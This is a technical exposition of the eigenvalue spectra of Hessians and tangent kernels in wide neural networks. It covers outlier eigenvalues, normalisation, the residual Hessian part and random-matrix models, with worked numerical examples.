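A simple case is a network with a linear activation, three layers of weights, one output, and n units in the input layer and in each of the two hidden layers. Here w = 1, v = 0.1 and there are 100 examples. Then α = 2 and every Bₗ is 1. The forward overlaps are 1, 1.1 and 1.2 for a single input, and 0, 0.1 and 0.2 for two different inputs, so κ₁ = 3.3/2 = 1.65 and κ₂ = 0.3/2 = 0.15. The table compares this network with a ReLU network of the same shape that has w = 2.

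| | Linear | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| κ₁ | 1.65 | 1.58 |
| κ₂ | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.33n | 0.83n |
| Next 99 eigenvalues | 0.03n | 0.023n |
| Mean eigenvalue | 1.65/n | 1.58/n |
| Critical learning rate at n = 1,000 | 0.0061 | 0.0024 |

The ReLU network has the larger outlier because its units never output negative values, so even perpendicular inputs overlap strongly after the first layer. In the linear network, the overlap comes only from the biases and grows with depth. The three layers of weights contribute 0.01n, 0.11n and 0.21n to the largest eigenvalue.

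At n = 1,000 the linear network has about two million parameters. Its mean eigenvalue is 0.00165 and its largest is 330. Karakida and colleagues computed all three statistics for 100 random networks at each width, using these two designs and a tanh network, and the results matched the formulas when the networks were wide. The mean matched even in narrow networks. This is good evidence for the predicted largest eigenvalue, but little evidence about whether the next 99 are equal.

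### From order n to order one

The NTK parametrisation replaces the order-n growth with a constant, because its prefactors divide the weights' contribution to the Gram matrix by n. *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* (Karakida, Akaho and Amari, 2019) works out the conversion.

The biases contribute negligibly in the standard parametrisation, because there are only about n of them against n² weights. The NTK parametrisation shrinks the weight derivatives but changes the bias derivatives only by a fixed factor, so weights and biases contribute comparable amounts. For the linear network above, the tangent-kernel recursion gives 3.6 on the diagonal and 0.6 elsewhere, of which the weights contribute 3.3 and 0.3. The largest eigenvalue of G is therefore 0.63, and the next 99 are 0.03. Dividing 0.33n by n would leave out the biases and give only about half the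 largest eigenvalue. The critical learning rate is 3.2 at every width.

### Bounding the number of large eigenvalues

By Markov's inequality, if non-negative numbers add up to S, at most S/k of them can be k or larger. The eigenvalues of G add up to ακ₁Cn, so Karakida and colleagues conclude that at most ακ₁Cn/k of them are k or larger, and that this number cannot exceed CN, the largest possible rank of G. The number of eigenvalues above a fixed size therefore grows no faster than n, regardless of the number of examples, while the number of parameters grows like n².

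In the worked case at n = 1,000, the eigenvalues add up to 3,300. For k = 1, Markov's inequality gives a bound of 3,300 eigenvalues, but the cap of 100 applies and equals the true number. The true number is 1 both at k = 100, where the bound is 33, and just above k = 30, where the bound is 100. The bound has the right order of growth for its purpose, but it can overstate the number of outliers by a factor of 100.

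### Learning rates on Gaussian data and images

Karakida and colleagues used their formula for the largest eigenvalue λ to calculate 2(1 + μ)/λ, the upper limit on the learning rate for gradient descent with momentum μ. They tested this limit on networks with four layers of weights and ten outputs, trained on squared error with μ = 0.9. They varied the width and the learning rate and recorded where the loss exploded.

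The first tests used 100 Gaussian inputs, with labels from a random network of the same design. After 100 steps, training had diverged at learning rates above the predicted ceiling. Some runs below the ceiling also diverged, but the range of learning rates where this happened shrank as the networks became wider. The other tests used 50,000 training images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, each normalised to mean zero and variance one. Training made a single pass through the data in mini-batches of 500. The formula again predicted usable learning rates well.

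The image tests are more informative because they violate several of the theory's conditions. Images are not independent Gaussian vectors. The theorem also concerns the curvature at a minimum whose weights are distributed like random ones, but the prediction used the variances at initialisation. The agreement suggests that the largest eigenvalue is not very sensitive to these conditions. It provides no evidence about the rest of the spectrum, because the ceiling depends only on λ.

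### Separate weights for the forward and backward pass

The original derivation of the recursion for Bₗ assumes that the backward pass uses a fresh set of random weights, which is known as the gradient independence assumption. In fact, backpropagation multiplies by the transposes of the same weight matrices that the forward pass used, so the derivatives depend on the unit outputs in a complicated way. The assumption leaves out this dependence.

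The shortcut gives the right answer for the networks considered here. Greg Yang first justified it rigorously in *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019), and Karakida and colleagues later cited his proof to drop the assumption from their basic theorem. The proof did not extend to batch normalisation, which rescales each unit by its mean and standard deviation over the examples. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019) attributes this to a singularity in the derivative of batch normalisation, although its simulations agreed with the shortcut.

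*Tensor Programs II* (Yang, 2020) gives a simple condition under which the shortcut gives the correct tangent kernel. The output weights must have mean zero, be independent of all other parameters and appear nowhere else in the network. Any interaction between a weight matrix and its own transpose then passes through the output weights, and averaging over those weights cancels it. The theorem covers convolutions, attention and batch normalisation as well as fully connected layers. Yang also constructs a network that violates the condition, where the shortcut gives the wrong kernel. *Tensor Programs III* (2020) extends the calculation to such networks.

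A randomly initialised fully connected network satisfies the condition, so the powers of n and the constants κ₁ and κ₂ are valid for it. Training makes the output weights depend on the other weights, so the condition no longer holds exactly.

### One dominant direction per output

The assumption about the inputs matters more. It gives every pair of different examples the same overlap, so the kernel contains no information about groups of similar examples, and each output can have only one dominant direction. *The Normalization Method for Alleviating Pathological Sharpness in Wide Neural Networks* (Karakida, Akaho and Amari, 2019) identifies this direction as the gradient of the output averaged over all examples. A step along it shifts the output by the same amount on every example.

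Clustered data would produce more outlier eigenvalues. Suppose the examples form two equal groups, and the constant is κ₂ + ε for pairs within a group and κ₂ − ε for pairs across groups. With many examples, the largest eigenvalue is still about ακ₂n, but there is a second of about αεn. It corresponds to the pattern over examples that is positive on one group and negative on the other. Both eigenvalues grow in proportion to n, but the formula for Gaussian inputs gives only the first.

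The remaining eigenvalues are not equal even when the inputs are Gaussian. A hundred Gaussian vectors in 1,000 dimensions are only roughly perpendicular, and the eigenvalues of their Gram matrix, divided by 1,000, range from about 0.47 to 1.73. In the linear example at n = 1,000, the formula puts 99 eigenvalues at 30. This is their correct average, but the spread in the Gram matrix would make them range from about 14 to 52 even if the hidden layers were infinitely wide.

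When there are many more examples than input dimensions, this group separates into distinct levels. *Neural Tangent Kernels and Fisher Information Matrices for Simple ReLU Networks* (Takeuchi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2025) studies a network with one hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained, with unlimited Gaussian data in d dimensions. The kernel has one eigenvalue near (2d + 1)/4π, d eigenvalues at 1/4 and about d²/2 eigenvalues near 1/(2π(d + 2)). For d = 100, these are one eigenvalue near 16, a hundred at 0.25 and about 5,000 near 0.0016. When d is large, the three levels account for more than 97% of the sum of all eigenvalues. The first level corresponds to the length of the input, the second to its individual coordinates and the third to products of coordinates.

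Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, find a similar arrangement in the Hessian at a minimum. Their ReLU network has 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs, and its training labels come from an identical network. Its Hessian has three outliers from the average gradients and, below them, 60 more large eigenvalues, one for each combination of input dimension and output. They also trained a network of modest width, with two hidden layers of 128 units, on CIFAR-10 images rescaled so that 100 input directions dominated. Its Hessian had nine outliers from the average gradients, but about 900 high-curvature directions in total.

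### Softmax outputs

Classifiers usually convert their C outputs into probabilities g₁, …, g_C with the softmax function and train on cross-entropy. The curvature of the loss on each example is a C × C matrix with gₖ(1 − gₖ) on the diagonal and −gₖgⱼ elsewhere. Karakida and colleagues show that inserting these matrices into G leaves the powers of n unchanged.

The constants depend on the loss. The C outliers coincide in the limit with squared loss but spread out with softmax, because the network assigns different probabilities to different classes. In random tanh networks of width 1,000 with ten classes, the softmax outliers were scattered over a wide range, while the squared-loss outliers clustered around a single predicted value.

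The paper counts C eigenvalues of order n, but with many examples only C − 1 of them can be outliers. The large eigenvalues are then approximately ακ₂n times those of the curvature matrix averaged over the examples. This averaged matrix has one eigenvalue of exactly zero, because adding the same number to all C outputs leaves every probability unchanged. Kühn and Rosenow make the same correction for their ten-class network and so count nine outliers.

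For the largest softmax eigenvalue, Karakida and colleagues derive only an upper and a lower bound. To see how tight they are, suppose there are ten classes and many examples, and the network gives every class a probability of 0.1. The averaged matrix then has nine eigenvalues of 0.1, so the largest softmax eigenvalue is 0.1 times its value for squared loss. The lower bound puts this factor at 0.09, and the upper bound puts it at 0.3. The upper bound is three times too high because it is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues, and here nine of them are equally large.

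The bounds hold for any set of probabilities, so they also apply during training as long as the kernel stays fixed. In a two-class network with hidden layers of 2,000 units, the largest eigenvalue fell towards zero as the predictions became confident, and the bounds fell with it.

### Removing the outliers by normalisation

The dominant directions are the average gradients, so subtracting each output's mean over the training examples should remove them, because the gradient of the shifted output then averages to zero. Karakida and colleagues prove that this works, but how much it helps depends on the number of examples.

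If N is fixed, the mean subtraction lowers the largest eigenvalue to α(κ₁ − κ₂)n/N, the value of the next group. In the linear example it falls from 0.33n to 0.03n, which is still proportional to n. If N grows in proportion to n, the eigenvalues in the next group no longer grow with n, and the mean subtraction lowers the largest eigenvalue from order n to between a constant and a multiple of √n.

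These bounds are far apart. Both contain a further non-negative constant that the theorem leaves unspecified, so for the linear network with N = n = 1,000, the lower bound is at least 3 and the upper bound is at least 95. The spread from the Gaussian inputs alone would put the largest eigenvalue at about 12, even with infinitely wide hidden layers. In simulations of ReLU and tanh networks with N = n, the largest eigenvalue stayed of order one as the width grew, so the lower bound has the right power of n. The paper describes both bounds as relatively loose and intended only to show the reduction.

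Unlike the basic theorem, this result depends on how accurate the separate-weights shortcut is at finite width. Subtracting the mean cancels the leading term of the Gram matrix, so the error in the backward overlaps is no longer negligible. If that error shrinks like n^(−q), with q at most 1/2, the largest eigenvalue is at least of order n^(1 − 2q) and at most of order n^(1 − q). The shortcut implies q = 1/2, and simulations agree. For ReLU networks, q has been proved to be at least 1/4, so the largest eigenvalue grows no faster than n^(3/4). Subtracting the mean therefore weakens the outliers whatever the exact value of q.

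Other kinds of normalisation do not have this effect. Dividing each output by its standard deviation changes only the constants. Batch normalisation only in the hidden layers leaves the largest eigenvalue of order n when the activation function is never negative, because the last hidden layer's outputs still have a positive mean. Layer normalisation, which rescales each example over the units of a layer, also leaves it of order n when there are more than two outputs. It subtracts a mean taken across the outputs for one example, so each output keeps its own average gradient. This result is for layer normalisation applied before the activation function, as in *Order and Chaos*.

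The change in the largest eigenvalue affects the learning rates at which training converges. Karakida and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three layers of weights on 1,000 Gaussian inputs for 1,000 steps. Without normalisation, wide networks diverged above a learning rate that fell as 1/n, as predicted. With the mean subtracted from the output, training converged at higher learning rates, and this limit on the learning rate no longer depended on the width.

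## The residual part: many eigenvalues that shrink as width grows

Until a network fits its training data, the Hessian also contains the residual part R, which weights the second derivatives of each output by the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. In the NTK parametrisation, as width tends to infinity with the data fixed, the Frobenius norm of R stays finite while its spectral norm tends to zero. This is possible because the number of non-zero eigenvalues grows as their size shrinks. A two-layer linear network shows how, since its Hessian spectrum can be computed exactly at every width.

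### A model with an exact spectrum

Take

f = (1/√n) Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ,

with one training example, input 1, target y, loss ½(f − y)² and error r = f − y. The 2n parameters start as independent Gaussians with variance one. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, used this model to study training with large steps.

The gradient of f has entries bᵢ/√n and aᵢ/√n. G is the outer product of this gradient with itself, so its only non-zero eigenvalue is the tangent kernel

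λ = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ² + bᵢ²),

which is close to 2 in a wide network. The only non-zero second derivatives pair each aᵢ with its own bᵢ, and each equals 1/√n. R therefore splits into n separate blocks [[0, r/√n],[r/√n, 0]], and every block has the eigenvalues r/√n and −r/√n.

| | Formula (r > 0) | n = 10,000, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues of R | ±r/√n, n of each | ±0.01, 10,000 of each |
| Tr(R) | 0 | 0 |
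| Tr(R²) | 2r² | 2 |
| Tr(R⁴) | 2r⁴/n | 0.0002 |
| Spectral norm of R | r/√n | 0.01 |
| Frobenius norm of GR | λr/√n | 0.02 |

Here Tr(G²) is 4, so R supplies a third of Tr(H²) even though its largest eigenvalue is 200 times smaller than that of G.

The full Hessian is just as explicit. R is r/√n times the matrix that swaps the a's with the b's. The gradient and its swapped copy span a plane, and outside that plane G is zero, so H has n − 1 eigenvalues at r/√n and n − 1 at −r/√n. The two eigenvalues within the plane are

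½(λ ± √(λ² + 4r(2f + r)/n)).

For n = 1, a = b = 1 and y = 0, these two eigenvalues are 3 and −1, as in the two-parameter network f = ab at the start. For n = 10,000, λ = 2 and f = r = 1, they are 2.00015 and −0.00015. R moves the outlier by only about r(2f + r)/(nλ), which is of order 1/n, even though the eigenvalues of R are of order 1/√n. This is because, by perturbation theory, the shift is roughly vᵀRv plus the squared length of Rv divided by λ, where v is the unit eigenvector of G, and both terms are of order 1/n.

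Raising the input dimension d only adds zero eigenvalues. In *Second-order regression models exhibit progressive sharpening to the edge of stability*, Agarwala, Pedregosa and Pennington (2022) solved the case of an input vector x, without the 1/√n prefactor. The Hessian of the output then has n eigenvalues at √(x·x), n at −√(x·x) and n(d − 1) at zero.

### When the error grows

R stays small only while the error does. With y = 0, Lewkowycz and colleagues show that a gradient step with learning rate η changes f and λ exactly as follows:

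f → (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) f,

λ → λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4).

If η lies between 2/λ and 4/λ, f first grows exponentially. With n = 10,000, λ = 2, η = 1.5 and f = 1 at the start, its size roughly doubles at each of the first few steps and peaks at about 57 after seven. By then, the eigenvalues of R, ±f/√n, have grown from ±0.01 to about ±0.57, and λ has fallen to about 1.27. Because λ is now below 2/η, f shrinks and training converges to a flatter minimum. The number of steps this takes grows like log n, so this behavior doesn't contradict limit theorems in which the training time is fixed as the width grows.

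R has zero trace in this model, so the trace of H equals the tangent kernel, as *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep neural networks* (2023) points out. *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training* (2023) tests the trace as a substitute for the sharpness and finds it adequate, except at a width of 512, where the sharpness "catapults" early in training and the trace does not. The exact formula explains such a gap, because a large error raises the top eigenvalue without changing the trace.

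### The first two moments in general

Jacot and colleagues prove the same pattern for smooth fully connected networks of any depth. Two functions carry the information about R. One is the trace of the Hessian of the output,

h(x) = Σⱼ ∂²f(x)/∂θⱼ²,

and the other is the inner product of two such Hessians,

Υ(x, x′) = Σⱼₖ (∂²f(x)/∂θⱼ∂θₖ)(∂²f(x′)/∂θⱼ∂θₖ).

For a single output, the definition of R gives, at any width,

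Tr(R) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ′(fᵢ) h(xᵢ),

Tr(R²) = (1/N²) Σᵢⱼ ℓ′(fᵢ) ℓ′(fⱼ) Υ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

What the limit adds is that Υ becomes deterministic and stays constant during training. It starts at Υ₁ = 0 and follows

Υₗ₊₁ = Υₗ K̇ₗ₊₁ + Θₗ² K̈ₗ₊₁ + 2Θₗ K̇ₗ₊₁,

where K̈ₗ₊₁ is the Gaussian average of σ″(u)σ″(u′) and the other symbols are those of the tangent-kernel recursion. The last term comes from pairs with one parameter in the newest layer and one below it, and the other two come from pairs that both lie below. In the two-layer linear model Θ₁ = K̇₂ = 1 and K̈₂ = 0, so Υ₂ = 2, which reproduces Tr(R²) = 2r². A third linear layer raises it to 6.

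The function h stays random. At initialisation, h and f are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and the mean of Tr(R) for squared loss depends on their correlation. With one hidden layer, this correlation has the same sign as the average of σ(u)σ″(u). The average is positive for softplus, because the function and its second derivative are both positive everywhere, and negative for arctangent, because its second derivative has the opposite sign to the function. The output of a linear or ReLU network is linear in each individual parameter, apart from the kinks in ReLU, so h and Tr(R) are zero.

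For ReLU, the limit of the second moment Tr(R²) depends on how one rounds off the kink. If the rounding covers an interval of length ε, the average of σ″(u)² grows like 1/ε, so the limit diverges as ε goes to zero. Pennington and Bahri avoid this by setting the second derivative of ReLU to zero, as automatic differentiation does, which makes the K̈ term vanish.

With that convention, the earlier pair of inputs at 60° gives Υ₂ = 1 for each input with itself and 1/3 between the two. If both errors are 1, Tr(R²) is 0.667, slightly more than the 0.611 for Tr(G²). The residual part can therefore have the larger sum of squared eigenvalues at the start of training, however wide the network is.

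### Why the higher moments vanish

The proof that Tr(R⁴) tends to zero uses induction on depth. Tr(R⁴) is a sum over cyclic products of four Hessians of the output. Adding a layer of n units puts a factor of 1/n² in front of each product. Once the lower layers are infinitely wide, different units of the new layer no longer interact, and only a single sum over n units remains. With the factor of 1/n², this sum is of order 1/n.

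For k ≥ 3, |Tr(Rᵏ)| is at most ‖R²‖‖R‖ᵏ⁻² in Frobenius norms. The first factor is the square root of Tr(R⁴), which tends to zero, and ‖R‖ stays bounded, so these moments all tend to zero. The spectral norm of R also tends to zero, because it is at most the fourth root of Tr(R⁴). This bound is loose. In the linear model at n = 10,000, the fourth root is 0.12, while the spectral norm is 0.01.

To combine the two parts, Jacot and colleagues show that the Frobenius norm of GR tends to zero. Expanding (G + R)ᵏ gives 2ᵏ products of G's and R's. Every mixed product contains a G next to an R somewhere, so its trace is at most ‖GR‖ times bounded factors, and it vanishes. Hence, in the limit,

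Tr(Hᵏ) ≈ Tr(Gᵏ) + Tr(Rᵏ),

and for k ≥ 3 only the first term survives.

Jacot and colleagues describe G and R as asymptotically orthogonal, meaning that GR tends to zero as width grows. The Frobenius norm of GR is at most the Frobenius norm of G times the spectral norm of R, so it must vanish once the spectral norm of R does, whatever directions the two matrices act on. This is weaker than exact orthogonality. If GR were exactly zero, each matrix would act only where the other is zero, and the non-zero eigenvalues of H would be those of G together with those of R. In the linear model, R stretches every direction, including the gradient direction, by the same factor r/√n, so it is invertible and GR cannot be exactly zero.

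Their experiment has the same ambiguity. For a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units and 256 MNIST digits, they plotted vᵀGv against vᵀRv for the first 20 eigenvectors v of each part. Where one was large, the other was small. But vᵀRv can be much smaller than the length of Rv. In the linear model with n = 10,000 and f = r = 1, for example, if v points along the gradient, vᵀRv is 0.0001 but Rv has length 0.01. This difference hardly matters for the outliers, but it does for eigenvalues of G as small as those of R, where the two parts can mix.

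### How the residual part decays

For squared loss the moments of R have closed formulas throughout training. Let r₀ be the vector of initial errors, h₀ the initial values of h on the training set, Θ̃ and Υ̃ the Gram matrices of the limiting kernels, and E = exp(−tΘ̃/N). Let Λ̃ hold the limits of the inner products between the gradients of h and of f, which determine how fast h changes. Then

Tr(R(t)) → (1/N) (h₀ − Λ̃Θ̃⁻¹(Id − E)r₀)ᵀ E r₀,

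Tr(R(t)²) → (1/N²) r₀ᵀ E Υ̃ E r₀.

The published corollary contains misprints. It has Id + E where the differential equations give Id − E, and only the minus sign makes the correction to h vanish at t = 0, as it must. It also omits from the exponent the factor 1/N that comes from the gradient of the averaged loss, and it reverses the sign of the term with h₀. During training, only Υ stays constant, while Tr(R²) falls as the errors shrink, so the paper's introduction is wrong to say that the second moment of R stays constant.

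How fast Tr(R²) falls depends on the pattern of the errors. In the two-input example, equal errors have shrunk to 11% of their initial size by t = 3, so Tr(R²) has fallen to about 1% of its initial value. Opposite errors have shrunk only to 45%, which leaves Tr(R²) at about 20%. The part of R that disappears last comes from errors along the kernel's eigenvectors with small eigenvalues.

### How many eigenvalues are not zero

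Each weight derivative is, as before, a unit's output times a backpropagated derivative. For one example and one output, the whole gradient therefore depends on the parameters only through two numbers per hidden unit, or 2(L − 1)n numbers in total. The Hessian of the output is the derivative of that gradient. By the chain rule it is a product of two matrices with 2(L − 1)n as their shared dimension, so its rank cannot exceed that number. R is a weighted sum of NC such Hessians, which gives

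rank(R) ≤ 2(L − 1)nNC.

In the two-layer linear model, the bound is 2n, and R attains it. With N examples and one output, however, the bound is N times too large. The second derivatives are proportional to the inputs, so their weighted sum behaves like that of a single example with input (1/N) Σᵢ rᵢxᵢ, and the rank of R is still at most 2n.

For L = 3, the bound drops below the number of parameters only when n exceeds roughly 4NC. For the earlier network with 26 million parameters and 256 examples, the bound is 5.1 million with one output and 51 million with ten. *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (2021) likewise finds that earlier upper bounds on the ranks of the two parts are too coarse to use, and sometimes larger than the parameter count. In the non-linear networks it tested, rank formulas derived for linear networks matched the number of eigenvalues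 that were clearly different from zero.

### One over the width, or one over its square root?

Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, reach similar conclusions by counting powers of n. Their rule applies to the average, over random weights, of a product of m factors, each of which is f or one of its derivatives. Two factors are connected if they share a summed parameter index, and these connections divide the factors into groups. The average grows no faster than n to the power nₑ + nₒ/2 − m/2, where nₑ is the number of groups with an even number of factors and nₒ is the number with an odd number.

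For squared loss, Tr(R²) contains two joined second derivatives and two unattached copies of f from the errors, so its exponent is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. For Tr(R⁴), the exponent is 1 + 2 − 4 = −1. Tr(GR) has one group of three and one unattached f, which also gives −1. All three exponents agree with the exact model.

The rule is a conjecture in general, but Dyer and Gur-Ari proved it for linear networks, for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation, and for deep ReLU networks when all inputs are equal. They tested it on other networks with widths from 128 to 8,192 and found no violation. The bound was usually tight, but *On the asymptotics of wide networks with polynomial activations* (2020) notes occasional differences for piecewise-linear activations. For instance, one quantity with a third derivative fell as 1/n for tanh and as 1/n² for ReLU.

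Dyer and Gur-Ari infer from the finite Tr(R²) that the eigenvalues of R scale as one over the square root of its dimension. That dimension is of order n with one hidden layer and n² with more, so by their estimate the Hessian's remaining eigenvalues scale as n^(−1/2) with one hidden layer and as n⁻¹ in deeper networks.

The figure for deeper networks must be a root mean square over all directions, most of which have eigenvalue zero. With N and C fixed, R has at most order n non-zero eigenvalues, and their squares add up to a constant. So at any depth, at least one eigenvalue must be of order n^(−1/2) or larger in magnitude.

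A three-layer linear network, f = (1/n) aᵀWb, confirms this. It has two hidden layers of n units, and we take one example with r = 1. If ω/√n is a non-zero eigenvalue of R, the eigenvector equations give ω − 1/ω = ±s, up to a correction confined to a few directions, where s is a singular value of W/√n. For a wide random matrix, these singular values fill the range from 0 to 2. Each gives four values of ω, with absolute values between 0.41 and 2.41. At n = 1,000, R has 4,000 non-zero eigenvalues, with absolute values from 0.013 to 0.076, and 998,000 zeros. The root mean square over all million directions is 0.0024, about five times smaller than the smallest non-zero eigenvalue in absolute value.

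The experiments don't settle the matter because they measure other quantities. Dyer and Gur-Ari estimated the root mean square eigenvalue of R and found the predicted n^(−1/2) scaling, but they did this only for one hidden layer, where the root mean square coincides with the typical eigenvalue size. For two hidden layers of ReLU units, they compared the top eigenvalues of the Hessian and the kernel on ten images from each of two MNIST classes and found a gap that shrank like 1/n. Eigenvalues of order n^(−1/2) in R would also produce that gap, as they do in the exact model. A footnote reports the same 1/n gap with one hidden layer, although their main formula allows a gap of order n^(−1/2).

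The Hessian's moments agree with the theorem of Jacot and colleagues. In ReLU networks with two hidden layers, the Hessian's first, third and fourth moments at initialisation were nearly equal to the kernel's, while its second moment differed from the kernel's by an amount comparable to its own size. After training, all four moments were close to the kernel's.

### A spike at zero

Researchers usually describe a large spectrum with a normalised density, which gives each of the P eigenvalues a weight of 1/P. In the fixed-data limit, this density collapses to a single spike at zero, and the outliers disappear from it. With two or more hidden layers, the number of non-zero eigenvalues is at most of order n, while P is of order n², so their share vanishes. With one hidden layer, the share can stay positive, but all except a fixed number of the eigenvalues shrink to zero.

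The bulk shrinks toward zero as width grows in both the two-layer and three-layer linear models, but its shape differs. In the two-layer model, the bulk eigenvalues sit at two values, ±r/√n, while in the three-layer model they form continuous bands on both sides of zero.

For one hidden layer of ReLU units, each unit contributes a pair of opposite eigenvalues, whose size depends on which examples activate it. In the two-input example with both errors equal to 1, a third of the units are active on both inputs and give ±0.87/√n, a third are active on only one input and give ±0.5/√n, and the rest give zeros. If the errors are 1 and −1 instead, every active unit gives ±0.5/√n. The shape of this part of the spectrum therefore depends on the errors as well as the architecture.

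Seeing any of this requires multiplying the eigenvalues by √n and averaging over order n of them. The relevant moments are then n^(k/2 − 1) Tr(Rᵏ), which stay finite in these examples, whereas the theorem states only that Tr(Rᵏ) tends to zero for k ≥ 3. The ReLU network with equal errors and a two-layer linear model with r² = 1/3 both have Tr(R²) = 0.667, but n Tr(R⁴) is 0.42 for the ReLU network and 0.22 for the linear model.

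## Random-matrix laws when the data grow with the network

More data can prevent the density of the Hessian's eigenvalues from collapsing onto zero. If N grows in proportion to P, the rank of G can grow with it, so a fixed share of the P eigenvalues can stay away from zero. For the tangent kernel's N × N Gram matrix, N only has to grow in proportion to n.

The spectrum's shape comes from noise that does not average out. Take N perpendicular inputs of unit length and pass them through a random linear layer of n units. On average, the Gram matrix of the outputs is the identity, but each entry is off by about 1/√n. With N fixed, these errors vanish as n grows, and every eigenvalue tends to 1. With N = n/2, about n²/4 such errors act together, and the eigenvalues range from 0.086 to 2.91 however large n becomes. Keeping them within 10% of 1 would require a width of about 400N. *Random Matrix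 Theory for Deep Learning* (Liao and Mahoney, 2026) describes this as the general pattern when dimensions grow together: a random matrix does not approach its mean in spectral norm, but averages over its eigenvalues converge to definite values.

### Four tools

The **Stieltjes transform** turns a spectrum into a function of a complex number z:

m(z) = (1/P) Σⱼ 1/(λⱼ − z).

The density at a point x is the value that the imaginary part of m(x + iη), divided by π, approaches as η shrinks to zero. The transform is useful because its limit often solves a short algebraic equation, even when the density has no simple formula.

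**Wigner's semicircle law** applies to a symmetric P × P matrix whose entries are independent, apart from the symmetry, with mean zero and variance s²/P. Its eigenvalues have the density

√(4s² − x²)/(2πs²)

between −2s and 2s, so half of them are negative.

The **Marchenko–Pastur law** applies to XXᵀ/N, where X is a P × N matrix of independent entries with mean zero and variance one. With φ = P/N, the density is

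√((x₊ − x)(x − x₋))/(2πφx), where x± = (1 ± √φ)².

If φ is above 1, a share 1 − 1/φ of the eigenvalues is exactly zero. The law describes how much a covariance matrix estimated from N samples spreads around the true one, here the identity. It is where the range from 0.47 to 1.73 for a hundred Gaussian vectors in 1,000 dimensions came from, with φ = 0.1. If the true covariance matrix has eigenvalues with some other distribution μ, the Marchenko–Pastur map gives the spectrum of the estimate through

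m(z) = ∫ dμ(t)/(t(1 − φ − φz m(z)) − z).

**Free addition** gives the spectrum of a sum of two large matrices from their separate spectra. In general the two spectra are not enough, because the sum also depends on how the eigenvectors line up. Suppose each matrix has half its eigenvalues at 1 and half at −1. If they share their eigenvectors, the sum can only have eigenvalues −2, 0 and 2. If a random rotation separates the two sets of eigenvectors, the eigenvalues of the sum fill the whole interval from −2 to 2. Mathematicians call matrices in the second kind of position free. For free matrices, set g = −m(x) and write x as a function of g in the form x = 1/g + k(g). The functions k then add:

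k_{A+B}(g) = k_A(g) + k_B(g).

For the semicircle k(g) = s²g, and for the Marchenko–Pastur law k(g) = 1/(1 − φg). (The usual name for k is the R-transform, which has nothing to do with the residual part R.)

### A model of the whole Hessian

Pennington and Bahri combined these tools into a model of the Hessian at critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. They treat the entries of the Jacobian J as independent Gaussians. This makes G a Wishart matrix, the type that the Marchenko–Pastur law describes, with φ = P/N. They treat R as a Wigner matrix with s² = 2ε, where ε is the training loss, because the mean squared error is 2ε. Finally, they assume that G and R are free. In units where the mean eigenvalue of G is 1, the two functions k add up to

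x = 1/g + 1/(1 − φg) + 2εg.

This is a cubic equation for g at each x, and its complex solutions give the density.

The model predicts which critical points are minima. At an edge of the spectrum, dx/dg = 0. The lower edge reaches zero when x = 0 and dx/dg = 0 hold at the same g, and eliminating g gives the critical loss

ε_c = (1 − 20φ − 8φ² + (1 + 8φ)^(3/2))/16.

Below ε_c the limiting density has no negative part, and above it a positive share of directions curves downwards.

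At φ = 1/4, with four examples per parameter, ε_c is (5.196 − 4.5)/16, or about 0.043. The eigenvalues of G lie between 0.25 and 2.25, and those of R at this loss lie between −0.59 and 0.59. R could push the lower edge of the Hessian spectrum well below zero if its most negative directions coincided with the flattest directions of G. Under free addition these directions rarely coincide, so the edge only just reaches zero. At φ = 1 the formula gives (27 − 27)/16 = 0, because the eigenvalues of G extend down to zero and any nonzero error produces negative curvature.

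Just above ε_c, the share of negative eigenvalues grows like the 3/2 power of ε − ε_c. This is because the density rises from its lower edge like a square root and the edge moves below zero roughly linearly in ε, so the area to the left of zero grows like the 3/2 power of the distance moved. Solving the cubic at φ = 1/4 gives about 0.22% negative eigenvalues when the loss is 10% above ε_c and 0.58% when it is 20% above. Pennington and Bahri report that simulations support the exponent.

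The location of the threshold, ε_c, is less secure than the 3/2 power. On a task where networks memorise their training data, the paper reports that the loss at minima is close to ½(1 − φ)², but does not explain why. Near φ = 1 the formula for ε_c behaves like (2/27)(1 − φ)³, a different power of 1 − φ, so rescaling the loss cannot make the two agree. The 3/2 power is more robust because it needs only a square-root edge, which many random-matrix models have.

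### Free or orthogonal

Freeness is a different relation between G and R from the asymptotic orthogonality that Jacot and colleagues proved for fixed data, and the third moment shows how they differ. Write tr for the trace divided by P. If G and R are free, R follows the semicircle and G has mean eigenvalue 1, then

tr(H³) = tr(G³) + 3 tr(G) tr(R²) = 1 + 3φ + φ² + 6ε.

The cross term 6ε would be absent if GR were zero. At φ = 1/4 and ε = ε_c, it adds 0.26 to 1.81.

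The two results do not conflict, because they apply to different limits. Orthogonality holds in the fixed-data limit, where the ordinary traces of G and R² stay finite. Dividing those traces by P sends them all to zero, so the freeness conditions would reduce to 0 = 0 there. Freeness is assumed in a limit where N grows with P and both matrices keep a positive share of non-zero eigenvalues. Neither statement establishes whether G and R are close to free in a particular finite network. R also need not look like a Wigner matrix. In the two-layer linear model, its non-zero eigenvalues take only two values.

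### When a Hessian is not a Wishart matrix

The assumption about G already fails in models without a hidden layer. Liao and Mahoney (2021), in *Hessian Eigenspectra of More Realistic Nonlinear Models*, study losses that depend on the parameters only through h = w·x, a family that includes logistic regression. Because h is linear in w, there is no residual part, and the full Hessian is

H = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ″(hᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ.

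The inputs are Gaussian, and N and the input dimension d grow at a fixed ratio. The limiting density depends on this ratio, the distribution of ℓ″ over the examples, and the distribution of the input covariance's eigenvalues. It is the Marchenko–Pastur law when ℓ″ is constant and the covariance is the identity.

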